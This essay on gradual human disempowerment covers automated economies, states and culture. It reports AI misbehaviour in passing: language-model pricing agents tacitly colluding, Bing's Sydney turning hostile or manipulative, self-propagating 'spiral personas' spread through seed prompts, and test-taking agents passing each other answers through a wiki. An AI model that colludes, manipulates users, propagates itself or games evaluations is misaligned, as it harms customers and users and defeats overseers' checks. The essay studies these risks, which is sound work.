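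In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, then collapse before automation is complete. The model was inspired by simulations that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. A plausible reason for the initial rise is that cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable for a while. If machines produce everything in a hospital except the nursing, the hospital can afford to pay nurses well. When machines can do most of the nursing too, many people compete for the few jobs left, and pay falls towards the cost of a machine.

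If that model is right, rising wages today would be weak evidence about wages in twenty years. But the model assumes that machines will eventually do every task. If people still want human nurses or footballers, some human work may stay well paid, though perhaps not enough to support everyone who now lives on a wage.

People can also live on dividends, rent or government payments, so Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but control a shrinking share of spending, and most production goes to projects such as vast computing centres whose purpose has nothing to do with humans. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to buy necessities because AI-run companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and sellers stop supplying goods that take a lot of resources to make. Entertainment might still be cheap,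 since it mostly needs computing.

An economy could prosper without human customers because companies also buy from each other, as the steel and robot makers do in Alexander's example. Their trade can continue as long as both companies reinvest what they earn and nobody takes the profits out to spend on something else. Owners are normally entitled to take profits out, so the argument needs a reason why they wouldn't, or why it wouldn't help most people if they did.

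Widespread share ownership would only partly solve the ten-company dilemma. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that giving workers shares returns some of the profit to people who spend it, which reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. In their model, a basic income raises living standards but doesn't change each company's incentive to automate.

### Why wouldn't the owners take the profits?

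Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on Critch's post that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal, but he thought it didn't determine what happens to the proceeds. He argued that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders can automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival, then hand over the profits when the shareholders ask. If food became desperately scarce, faithful AI systems would put as much effort into securing food as they put into securing electricity. Christiano concluded that if the shareholders in Critch's story starve anyway, their AI systems must have stopped serving them, which is the familiar problem of a misaligned AI.

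Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors hold fewer of them, even after the system warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Each small loss of control seems worthwhile to the board that accepts it. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to negotiate a halt, and antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, may make an agreement harder to reach. Critch added that if each of a million steps preserves 99.99 per cent of what people care about, almost nothing is left at the end.

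Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners happy with each decision, while drifting further and further from what they want, is a central example of misalignment. They were partly arguing over the word "misalignment", since Critch was describing directors who knowingly give up oversight and Christiano was describing the system they end up with. But they also disagreed about how much of a competitive advantage a company gains by neglecting human interests.

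Christiano thought owners gained only a tiny advantage by reinvesting more of their income. He compared owners who reinvest 99 per cent with one who reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. He added that taxes typically transfer far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the second owner loses even less, just under a third.

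The same calculation is less favourable to people who save at ordinary rates. Christiano put the global savings rate at about 25 per cent. An owner who reinvested only that much would become about ten times richer while the economy grew 10,000-fold, leaving them with roughly a thousandth of their original share. Nobody in this example starves and no AI disobeys anyone, but almost all decisions about what to produce pass to those who spend almost nothing on themselves. Whether this relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on whether people need influence over the economy or only an income from it.

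Critch thought the advantage could be large early on. In his example, part of one country's business world quietly puts efficiency above everything else. This makes the country stronger, rivals copy it, and each step is too small to alarm their leaders. Christiano asked why people who care only about growth would outcompete people who care about other things and invest patiently. He also wanted a concrete example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating with each other better than their governments do. Critch suggested that companies skilled at bargaining might agree to charge each other lower prices, but Christiano was not persuaded that this would favour companies indifferent to people.

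Other commenters challenged both of them. One pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the water its shareholders drink, so an AI that faithfully maximised the price could harm every owner. Another argued that a few governments control enough of the world economy to impose a halt, and that faithful AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a race this century in which rival cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

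Christiano's objection assumes that owners can enforce their rights, and that AI systems serve the owners' real interests without much loss of speed or growth. Critch's argument requires oversight to put companies at enough of a disadvantage to affect who wins, and companies and governments to keep failing to agree even as the danger becomes visible. If the AI systems do serve their owners faithfully, Critch's scenario in which everybody dies is hard to defend without a war or a very long run of bad decisions.

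The objection is much weaker for people who own no shares. Even if companies faithfully serve their shareholders, people who live on wages alone would have to rely on a government willing to tax those shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most people could lose their economic influence this way even if the machines do as they are told.

### When trading programs produce results nobody chose

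Evidence about automated markets is more modest than these scenarios. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and soon regained much of the loss. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators described how a large investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. The program set its selling speed by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and began reselling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

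For a few minutes this was a runaway process. It stopped after a simple rule at the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Explanations of the crash still differ, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that they said had contributed to it. Under any of these explanations, the programs' owners did not want the crash.

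Pricing programs can also produce an unwanted result that is less noticeable and lasts longer. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two competing programs set prices in a simulated market, each learning by trial and error which prices earned it the most. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts how the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then returned to the high price. Other researchers have argued that some results of this kind occur because the programs didn't explore enough alternatives.

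In the German petrol market, profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices high without an agreement. It is hard to challenge under antitrust law, because a violation generally requires an agreement.

Language models can keep prices high without being trained to set prices or told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-4 did this while competing in pairs for 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions altered how high prices went. The paper also reports that the agents' written plans often showed concern about starting a price war.

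Lee's own experiment puts four sellers in each market and gives every seller a language model. The instruction is to maximise long-run profit. Each round, the model sees the last 20 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and chooses a new price. It can't communicate with the others. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. Competition would bring the price to about 1.33, and a monopoly would charge 2.05. Holding the monopoly price isn't easy, because a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay put raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. The results when all four sellers used the same model were:

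| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs close to monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 4 of 20 |

The oddest results came from the GPT markets, where prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. This hurt buyers, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs. Prices stayed at 3.00, the price each seller had happened to start with, and the sellers made less than half the competitive profit, though they described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

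High prices also did not depend on punishment, unlike those set by Calvano's programs. After the first 30 rounds, the Claude and Gemini sellers mostly stopped reacting when a rival newly undercut them, lowering their price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. In mixed markets, DeepSeek took advantage of this and earned the most of the four models. Gemini, which tended to pull prices up, earned less than DeepSeek or Claude.

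*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect different models to have trouble coordinating. If one seller is less patient than another, it has more to gain from undercutting now and cares less about the price war that follows. However, Lee found no significant difference on average between mixed markets and markets with a single model. Markets with one seller of each model captured only 2 per cent of the extra monopoly profit, against 40 per cent for the average single-model market, but this difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

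How a company sets up its agent may matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of 28 pairings of conventional learning programs had reached the competitive range, charging little more than cost. Language models that set a new price every round and saw a raw record of recent rounds and their rivals' prices could keep prices high when they played against each other. Other language models received only a summary and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, how often to charge each possible price. When these played against agents of the same type, prices fell towards the competitive level. Companies that knew this could therefore change the result without changing the model.

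These experiments support the claim that automated companies can settle into a pattern that none of their owners chose. They fit Critch's story less well in another respect, because the Production Web depends on competition strong enough to put companies with human managers out of business, whereas sellers that keep prices high help inefficient rivals survive. If pricing agents weakened competition across the economy, they might slow the replacement of human managers even while overcharging customers.

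The markets in these studies are also far from self-sustaining. The experimenters simulate the customers with an equation, fix the cost of production and pay for the computing. The agents never buy materials, build a factory or sell to one another, and they stop when the experiment ends. Bichler and colleagues note that even in commerce, software vendors now offer agents that prepare price changes for a human to approve. A closer test of the Production Web would track how much automated companies buy from one another, whether they could pay for their own power and repairs, and what share of their output still goes to people.

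## Companies and states that no longer depend on people

The pricing agents in those experiments reached results that nobody had decided on. Companies and states are better candidates for group agents than markets are, because a board or a cabinet can adopt a goal and give orders to pursue it. So far, though, those orders have nearly always depended on people, who might refuse to carry them out.

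In March 1920, right-wing officers and politicians seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of a new German government. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. But human discretion doesn't always favour democracy. Kapp could take Berlin because army commanders had refused to send troops against the rebels.

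### What people inside an institution can do

Kulveit and colleagues point out that this discretion exists at every level of a state, down to the officials who apply the law. A government also has to be careful how it treats the part of the population its soldiers come from.

An AI system can refuse orders too. Developers already train models to decline some requests, and a parliament could require military AI systems to reject illegal commands. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas a general has to persuade or replace soldiers one at a time. Kulveit and colleagues list obedience among the reasons governments will want AI officials. If the government really controls them, they won't take bribes, build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience. A state trying to reduce corruption could therefore lose an important check on its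 power.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 10 people know, the chance is about 10 per cent. Even if the AI model had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plan, 300 copies of it wouldn't raise the chance back to 95 per cent, because copies that see the same material will tend to make the same choice. Automation also leaves detailed records of who ordered what, which could help investigators, but only if somebody outside has the right to read them.

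Strikes work because replacing the workers is expensive or impossible. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead. They also mention that many people avoid jobs in industries they consider harmful, which puts a quieter pressure on those industries. Competent AI could fill those jobs.

Resigning can also be a public protest, as well as depriving an employer of labour. In 1973, the American attorney general and his deputy resigned when President Nixon told them to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. That kind of protest could survive extensive automation, as long as a few well-known people still hold senior posts and know what is going on.

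Taxpayers can refuse as well. Millions of people in Britain didn't pay the poll tax introduced in 1990, and the government soon abandoned it. If AI companies supplied most of a state's revenue, a similar refusal would cost the state little.

The power of votes comes from law, so people who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law means. A government that could predict protests and break them up early would also have less to fear from ignoring voters. Rulers who lose elections usually leave office partly because they expect that officials and soldiers would otherwise stop obeying them, so elections may depend on the other checks more than they appear to.

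### Why states came to need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because rulers needed taxes and soldiers from the population and had to offer something in return. States needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated recruits for mass armies, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. On this account, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped prepare the way for democracy two generations later by investing in education and the rule of law.

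Needing people can also give a state reasons to control them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on the origins of public schooling, but she argues that rulers often expanded primary schools after violent unrest because they wanted obedient citizens. A state that relies on its citizens seems certain to take an interest in them, but how well it treats them depends on what else they can threaten to do.

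Competition between states limits how much choice each has about automation. In a 2024 study quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, MacInnes and colleagues argue that competition makes whatever is effective mandatory "whether or not it is good for people". For much of the past two centuries, having a literate and healthy population helped states compete. If AI systems become better soldiers and administrators, a country that insists on humans may fall behind one that doesn't, just as in Critch's stories about companies.

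An automated state might be pleasant to live in for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues expect less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, but they also expect citizens to gradually lose any means of changing what the government does. In their worst case, the state comes to treat human decisions as a security risk, and the law becomes so complicated that nobody can understand it without AI.

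### What oil does to democracy

A state funded by oil needs taxpayers less, so oil states are a partial test of this argument. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income is rent, which here means payments from abroad that few citizens work to earn.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether fuel exports predicted how democratic a state was five years later. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the state already was. Each extra percentage point of national income from fuel exports went with a score about 0.035 lower. For states as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola, where the share was about 45 per cent, this comes to roughly 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits the explanation that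 oil money goes straight to the government and oil production employs few people.

The results suggest that taxation explains only part of oil's effect on democracy. States that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and goods were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. The estimated effect was also much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, an oil find worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the democracy score by 0.93 if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

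Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that oil holds back democracy. Countries with oil may have been autocratic for other reasons before anyone drilled a well, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for oil to have this effect. They also concluded that 45 of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined had either benefited politically or been unaffected. Ross's original study was vulnerable to this criticism, because he reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he made a similar within-country comparison.

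Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies that produced oil worth at least $100 per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other autocracies. After 1980, those without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, the gap was fivefold. Andersen and Ross think this is because foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. They also criticised the conclusion about the 53 states. Most of those states had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had moved further. Lall reached a similar conclusion about the 1970s after using statistical estimates to fill in missing data.

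Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak year of oil production. Democracy scores had been flat before the peak. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points higher, relative to the general trend among the countries studied. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy and competition in elections increased. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about claiming causation, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Still, the pattern would be expected if governments start to listen to citizens when they need their money again.

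The effect isn't universal. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it may exist only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while earning large resource revenues, and oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

The oil studies support the direction of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, at least for poorer and less democratic countries since about 1980. They are little help in estimating how far AI could reduce people's influence over a state. A loss of 1.5 points out of 10 is serious, but far from producing a government that nobody can influence.

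On the other hand, oil revenue pays for soldiers and officials without replacing them. Before 1979, Iran spent much of its oil wealth on its armed forces, but the Shah still fell after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral. A state with automated oil fields and an automated army would have been harder to bring down, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

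Who receives the money also matters. Oil seems to have become a problem for democracy when governments took the profits from companies. If AI companies keep most of their profits, a government may become dependent on a few firms instead of becoming independent of everyone. Citizens might lose influence either way, but if the companies keep the profits, they would gain that influence. Rich democracies, where much of the early automation is likely to happen, also have more in common with Norway than with Angola. Ross found no visible harm from oil in Norway, but Norway still needs its people's taxes and labor, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a democracy that needed neither.

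### How one system's drift feeds another's

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between companies, states and culture can work in either direction. A healthy state could restrain companies that no longer need people, and a healthy culture could restrain the state. But companies also lobby governments, governments use schools and the media to shape what people believe, and people who have come to accept something are less likely to resist it. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes towards smoking.

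A small calculation with invented numbers shows when such links become dangerous. Let *c* and *s* measure how far companies and the state have drifted from what people want. Suppose each corrects a fifth of its own drift in every period but also takes on some of the other's:

next *c* = 0.8*c* + 0.3*s*

next *s* = 0.8*s* + 0.3*c*

If both institutions start with a drift of 10 and each takes on three tenths of the other's drift, both rise to 11, then 12.1, and keep growing. Without the links, both would fall back towards zero. If each takes on only a tenth of the other's drift, both fall to 9, then 8.1. So two institutions that can each correct their own drift may still keep drifting further when linked, but only if the links are strong enough. Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies and states.

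Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse, which Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden." Suppose AI puts most people out of work and the government taxes the AI companies to support them. People would have an income, but they would now depend on the state they used to fund, so the state would have more leverage over them and they would have less over it. Giving the government power to protect people from manipulative AI content carries a similar risk, because the government could use that power to decide what people may say.

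Governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned much of the advertising, and smoking declined in many countries. Scientists, lawyers, voters and company insiders who leaked documents all contributed. Their success shows that correction, like drift, can spread between systems. But that success depended on people in roles that AI might later fill.

### Is the runaway institution an old problem?

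By 2023, the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, had become a popular image for language models. In an essay for *The Economist* that year, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that people had already lived for centuries with shoggoths they couldn't control, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. These collectives process information on a scale that no individual can follow, and they can operate without any regard for individuals.

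Farrell and Shalizi, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, developed the comparison in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They see a large model as a new way for people to use what other people know, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, and reject the view that it is an intelligent agent. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a government statistic summarises the lives of millions of people. A language model does something similar with what people have written. Each makes a vast amount of information usable by leaving out most of the detail.

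Leggett (2021), whom Kulveit and colleagues discuss, describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". In many countries they have some of the legal rights of people without the moral restraints, and where regulation is weak, the law can oblige them to harm the public if that serves their shareholders. If he is right, corporations are already misaligned artificial agents, and AI would make them faster and cheaper to run.

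This view is somewhat reassuring, because societies have centuries of experience in using competition law, independent courts and labour unions to restrain companies and officials that become too powerful. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the powerful institutions of the past still ran on human work. If people starve, a bureaucracy that relies on human clerks will stop working, but one staffed by AI systems may not.

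Kulveit and colleagues are worried about what happens when large models replace the people inside institutions. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies doesn't address this worry, because it is about how the models resemble those older institutions. Whether a model is really an agent hardly matters for their argument, since any technology that can do a clerk's job makes the clerk unnecessary.

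### Institutions with both human and AI members

James Evans also co-wrote a more optimistic paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). It argues that intelligence will grow mainly in institutions that combine people and AI systems, and that the usual picture of one machine improving itself without limit is almost certainly wrong. On this account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond a single lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the system did for the whole economy, so in a practical sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

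Evans and colleagues see the same thing happening inside AI models. In an earlier study, two of them and their co-authors found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems by producing something like a debate between different points of view, though nobody trained them to do this. They tested the effect of the debate by encouraging it, and report that it helps explain why the models are more accurate. Evans and colleagues expect a similar pattern on a much larger scale, with people directing groups of AI agents, and agents copying themselves to handle parts of a problem. This forecast relies on an analogy, and evidence about how one model reasons is only weak evidence of how a ministry staffed by people and AI agents would behave.

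They do take the question of control seriously. They write that training an AI with human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child, and can't scale to billions of agents. They would rely instead on roles and rules, as a court does. A labour ministry's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI in the courts might check the government's AI. Without such checks, they warn, the American financial regulator will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to police collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms.

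This answers the oversight problem better than hoping people can keep up unaided. But as the leak calculation suggests, the ministry, the court and the company may all miss the same thing if they use copies of the same model. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that officials who review AI decisions will need still more AI to understand them.

Evans and colleagues say that humans will keep filling some roles while AI agents fill others. But they also say that a court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever occupies them. This is very close to Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process, and it would let an institution replace its human members one by one while appearing to carry on as before. A jury would keep human members only if the law required it, and that law would need defenders who still had some power.

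## Culture that spreads through AI systems

A law that reserves jury seats for humans will last only as long as enough people care about it. What people care about is part of culture. Kulveit and colleagues fear that once AI systems write, choose and repeat much of that culture, humans could lose control of it, as they could of an economy or a state.

### Two limits on harmful ideas

The argument draws on the theory of cultural evolution that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out in the 1980s. In this theory, people differ in what they believe and do (variation), learn from one another (transmission), and copy some versions more than others (selection). Suppose the bakers in a town let their dough rise for different lengths of time, and each teaches apprentices to use the same timing. If the bakers who let it rise longer sell more bread and take on more apprentices, most of the town's bakers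 will do the same a few generations later, perhaps without anyone knowing why it works.

An idea can spread without being good. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) point out in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that models in which people copy each other without any preferences, and occasionally invent something new, match how baby names, pottery decorations and pop songs rise and fall in popularity. Kulveit and colleagues write that some cultural variants spread because they help people, while others exploit psychological weaknesses or rely on coercion.

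The first limit on cultural variants, helpful or harmful, is that they have all needed human carriers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had to convert or adopt people to replace members who died. They had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have a handful now. The second limit is competition between communities. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved, and the British took much of their land.

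As that case shows, the limits end a harmful belief but don't prevent the harm it does. They also do little to protect outsiders, since a belief that justifies robbing the neighbours may work very well for the community that holds it. The second limit depends on neighbouring communities, so it wouldn't stop a belief that had taken over every community on Earth.

### How AI could loosen both

AI systems already write songs, stories and essays, and they suggest wording to people who write their own. They may also become much of the audience. Kulveit and colleagues expect human creators to cater to AI readers, as many now cater to recommendation algorithms. Versions of a work or idea that AI systems can easily understand and pass on would then have an advantage over versions that suit people.

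Societies took decades to learn some caution about spam, online propaganda and addictive games, and AI could also produce new versions of these faster than people learn to recognise them. Finally, much of what AI systems write ends up online, where developers collect text to train new models, so a phrase or a character can pass from one generation of models to the next without anybody intending it.

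An idea carried by AI systems could outlive its last human believer. If machines grew the food and ran the hospitals, a community could also hold a ruinous belief for much longer before collapsing. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Human culture might flourish too, while having little influence on what happens.

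How much AI would have to contribute depends on how well an idea spreads already. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each person who holds a belief passes it on to 0.7 new people on average before losing interest. The belief dies out. Now suppose chatbots pick it up from what its carriers post and pass it on to another 0.5 people per carrier. The total is 1.2, and the belief spreads. Starting from 1,000 carriers, the number of new carriers in each round is:

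| Round | People only (0.7) | People and AI (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 490 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 168 | 2,488 |
| 10 | 28 | 6,192 |

The belief can now also harm its carriers more and still survive. If it made them so ill or so unpopular that they passed it on to only 0.55 people themselves, the chatbots' 0.5 would still bring the total to 1.05. A developer could stop it without eliminating the chatbots' contribution, because cutting that from 0.5 to anything below 0.3 would bring the total under 1.

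The belief still needs people in this example, because the chatbots only repeat what human carriers post. In the stronger case, AI systems pass the belief to each other. If each AI carrier passed it to 1.1 other AI systems, 1,000 carriers would produce about 2,600 new ones in the tenth round, even if no human believed it. The belief still wouldn't be self-sustaining, because somebody would be paying for the computers.

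### Sydney and the spiral personas

The usual example of a character returning through training data is Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and later models trained on these posts and articles. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They also say that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

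Sydney survived mostly because people published the transcripts, which they found funny or alarming, and someone still has to write a prompt to bring the persona back. A model trained on enough detective stories can also imitate Sherlock Holmes, which doesn't raise concerns that the character is spreading. Sydney shows that a pattern produced by one model can survive in others, but nobody has measured whether it would spread without people deliberately prompting for it.

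In 2025, people started posting online on behalf of AI characters that claimed to have woken up. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and called the characters "spiral personas" after a symbol they wrote about constantly. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a boom at the start of April, days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. By June, many users and their personas were publishing "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. They also made "spores", collections of text that let a user revive a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked. Many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models.

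This looks a lot like cultural evolution, with people involved at nearly every step. Users looked for seeds, pasted them into chatbots, set up forums and carried messages from one persona to another. Activity declined noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Lopez was searching for cases, so we can't tell from the post how common they were or how many new personas each one led to.

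Some of the similarity between personas may not be due to spreading. Lopez notes that users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own private insights, which suggests that the model was giving many people the same ideas independently. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which a language model wrote messages meant to spread among AI agents. Talk of resonance, echoes and mirrors, which resembles the spiral personas' style, appeared in 29 per cent of fresh messages and 22 per cent of those that had spread best. Selection can't explain this language, since it was at least as common beforehand. Most of the other models tested used it too.

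### Conventions that nobody chose

Experiments show more clearly how AI systems influence each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, two random agents separately picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns and didn't know that it belonged to a group. Even so, the whole group settled on one letter. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

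Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference on their first turn. The bias appeared as agents built up different memories of matches and failures. In simpler games with two letters, agents nearly always repeated a choice that had just matched and dropped one that hadn't, and by the third turn they favored one of the two. Testing the agents one at a time before the game would not have revealed this bias. The researchers also added agents that always gave the losing letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to it. The number needed depended on the model and on which letter the group was using.

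Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such games during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that repeating a successful word may be trivial for one agent, but that this doesn't explain the collective bias or the tipping points. This is a reasonable defence of the group effect, but the researchers supplied the game, the options and the points, and the agents were choosing between letters that meant nothing to them.

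A larger study removed the points too. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes how researchers gave each agent one of two arbitrary options, then showed one agent at a time everybody's current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree. Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority, some more strongly than others. The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest size tested. Giordano De Marzo, one of the researchers, told Öz that such agreement was a basic ingredient of cooperation and didn't show that agents could work together on complex tasks.

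Neither experiment passed anything down to new agents. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added inheritance in a 2024 experiment, using a game in which agents could give resources away and the recipient got twice what the giver lost. The more successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Generosity grew over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among GPT-4o agents, and results varied between runs of the same model. The experimenters decided which agents survived, and if they had rewarded harmful behavior, the agents might have inherited that instead.

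In 2026 a similar process happened outside the laboratory. AI agents taking a timed test for OpenAI discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to pass each other answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so one group could pass on what it learned to the next only through the wiki. De Marzo and colleagues analysed 1,201 usernames, which the agents had built from pieces such as "Open", "Research" and "Scout". The names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. If a fifth of recent names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new names did too. A simulation in which newcomers copied pieces from the last 30 names and invented a new piece 7 per cent of the time produced 252 different pieces.

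The agents copied vocabulary in much the same way. When the more common form on the page in front of them differed from the one in the wiki's recent edits, they followed the page 72 per cent of the time. The wiki had the least human help of all these cases. People had built the test and the website, but nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or suggested what they should call themselves. De Marzo and colleagues know what was visible to each agent but not what it read, so they can't rule out other explanations. They worry most that someone could easily steer such a population, since whoever writes on a page first can set the convention for everyone who comes later.

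### Who was talking on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to show culture spreading through AI systems on a huge scale. Within days its agents were debating their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and following a religion about crustaceans. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted over two million registered agents and reported that no human users took part in the interaction.

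Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested that description by looking at when agents posted. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while an owner who tells it to post will make the timing less regular. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps averaging four hours with a standard deviation of one hour would give 0.25. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as influenced by humans.

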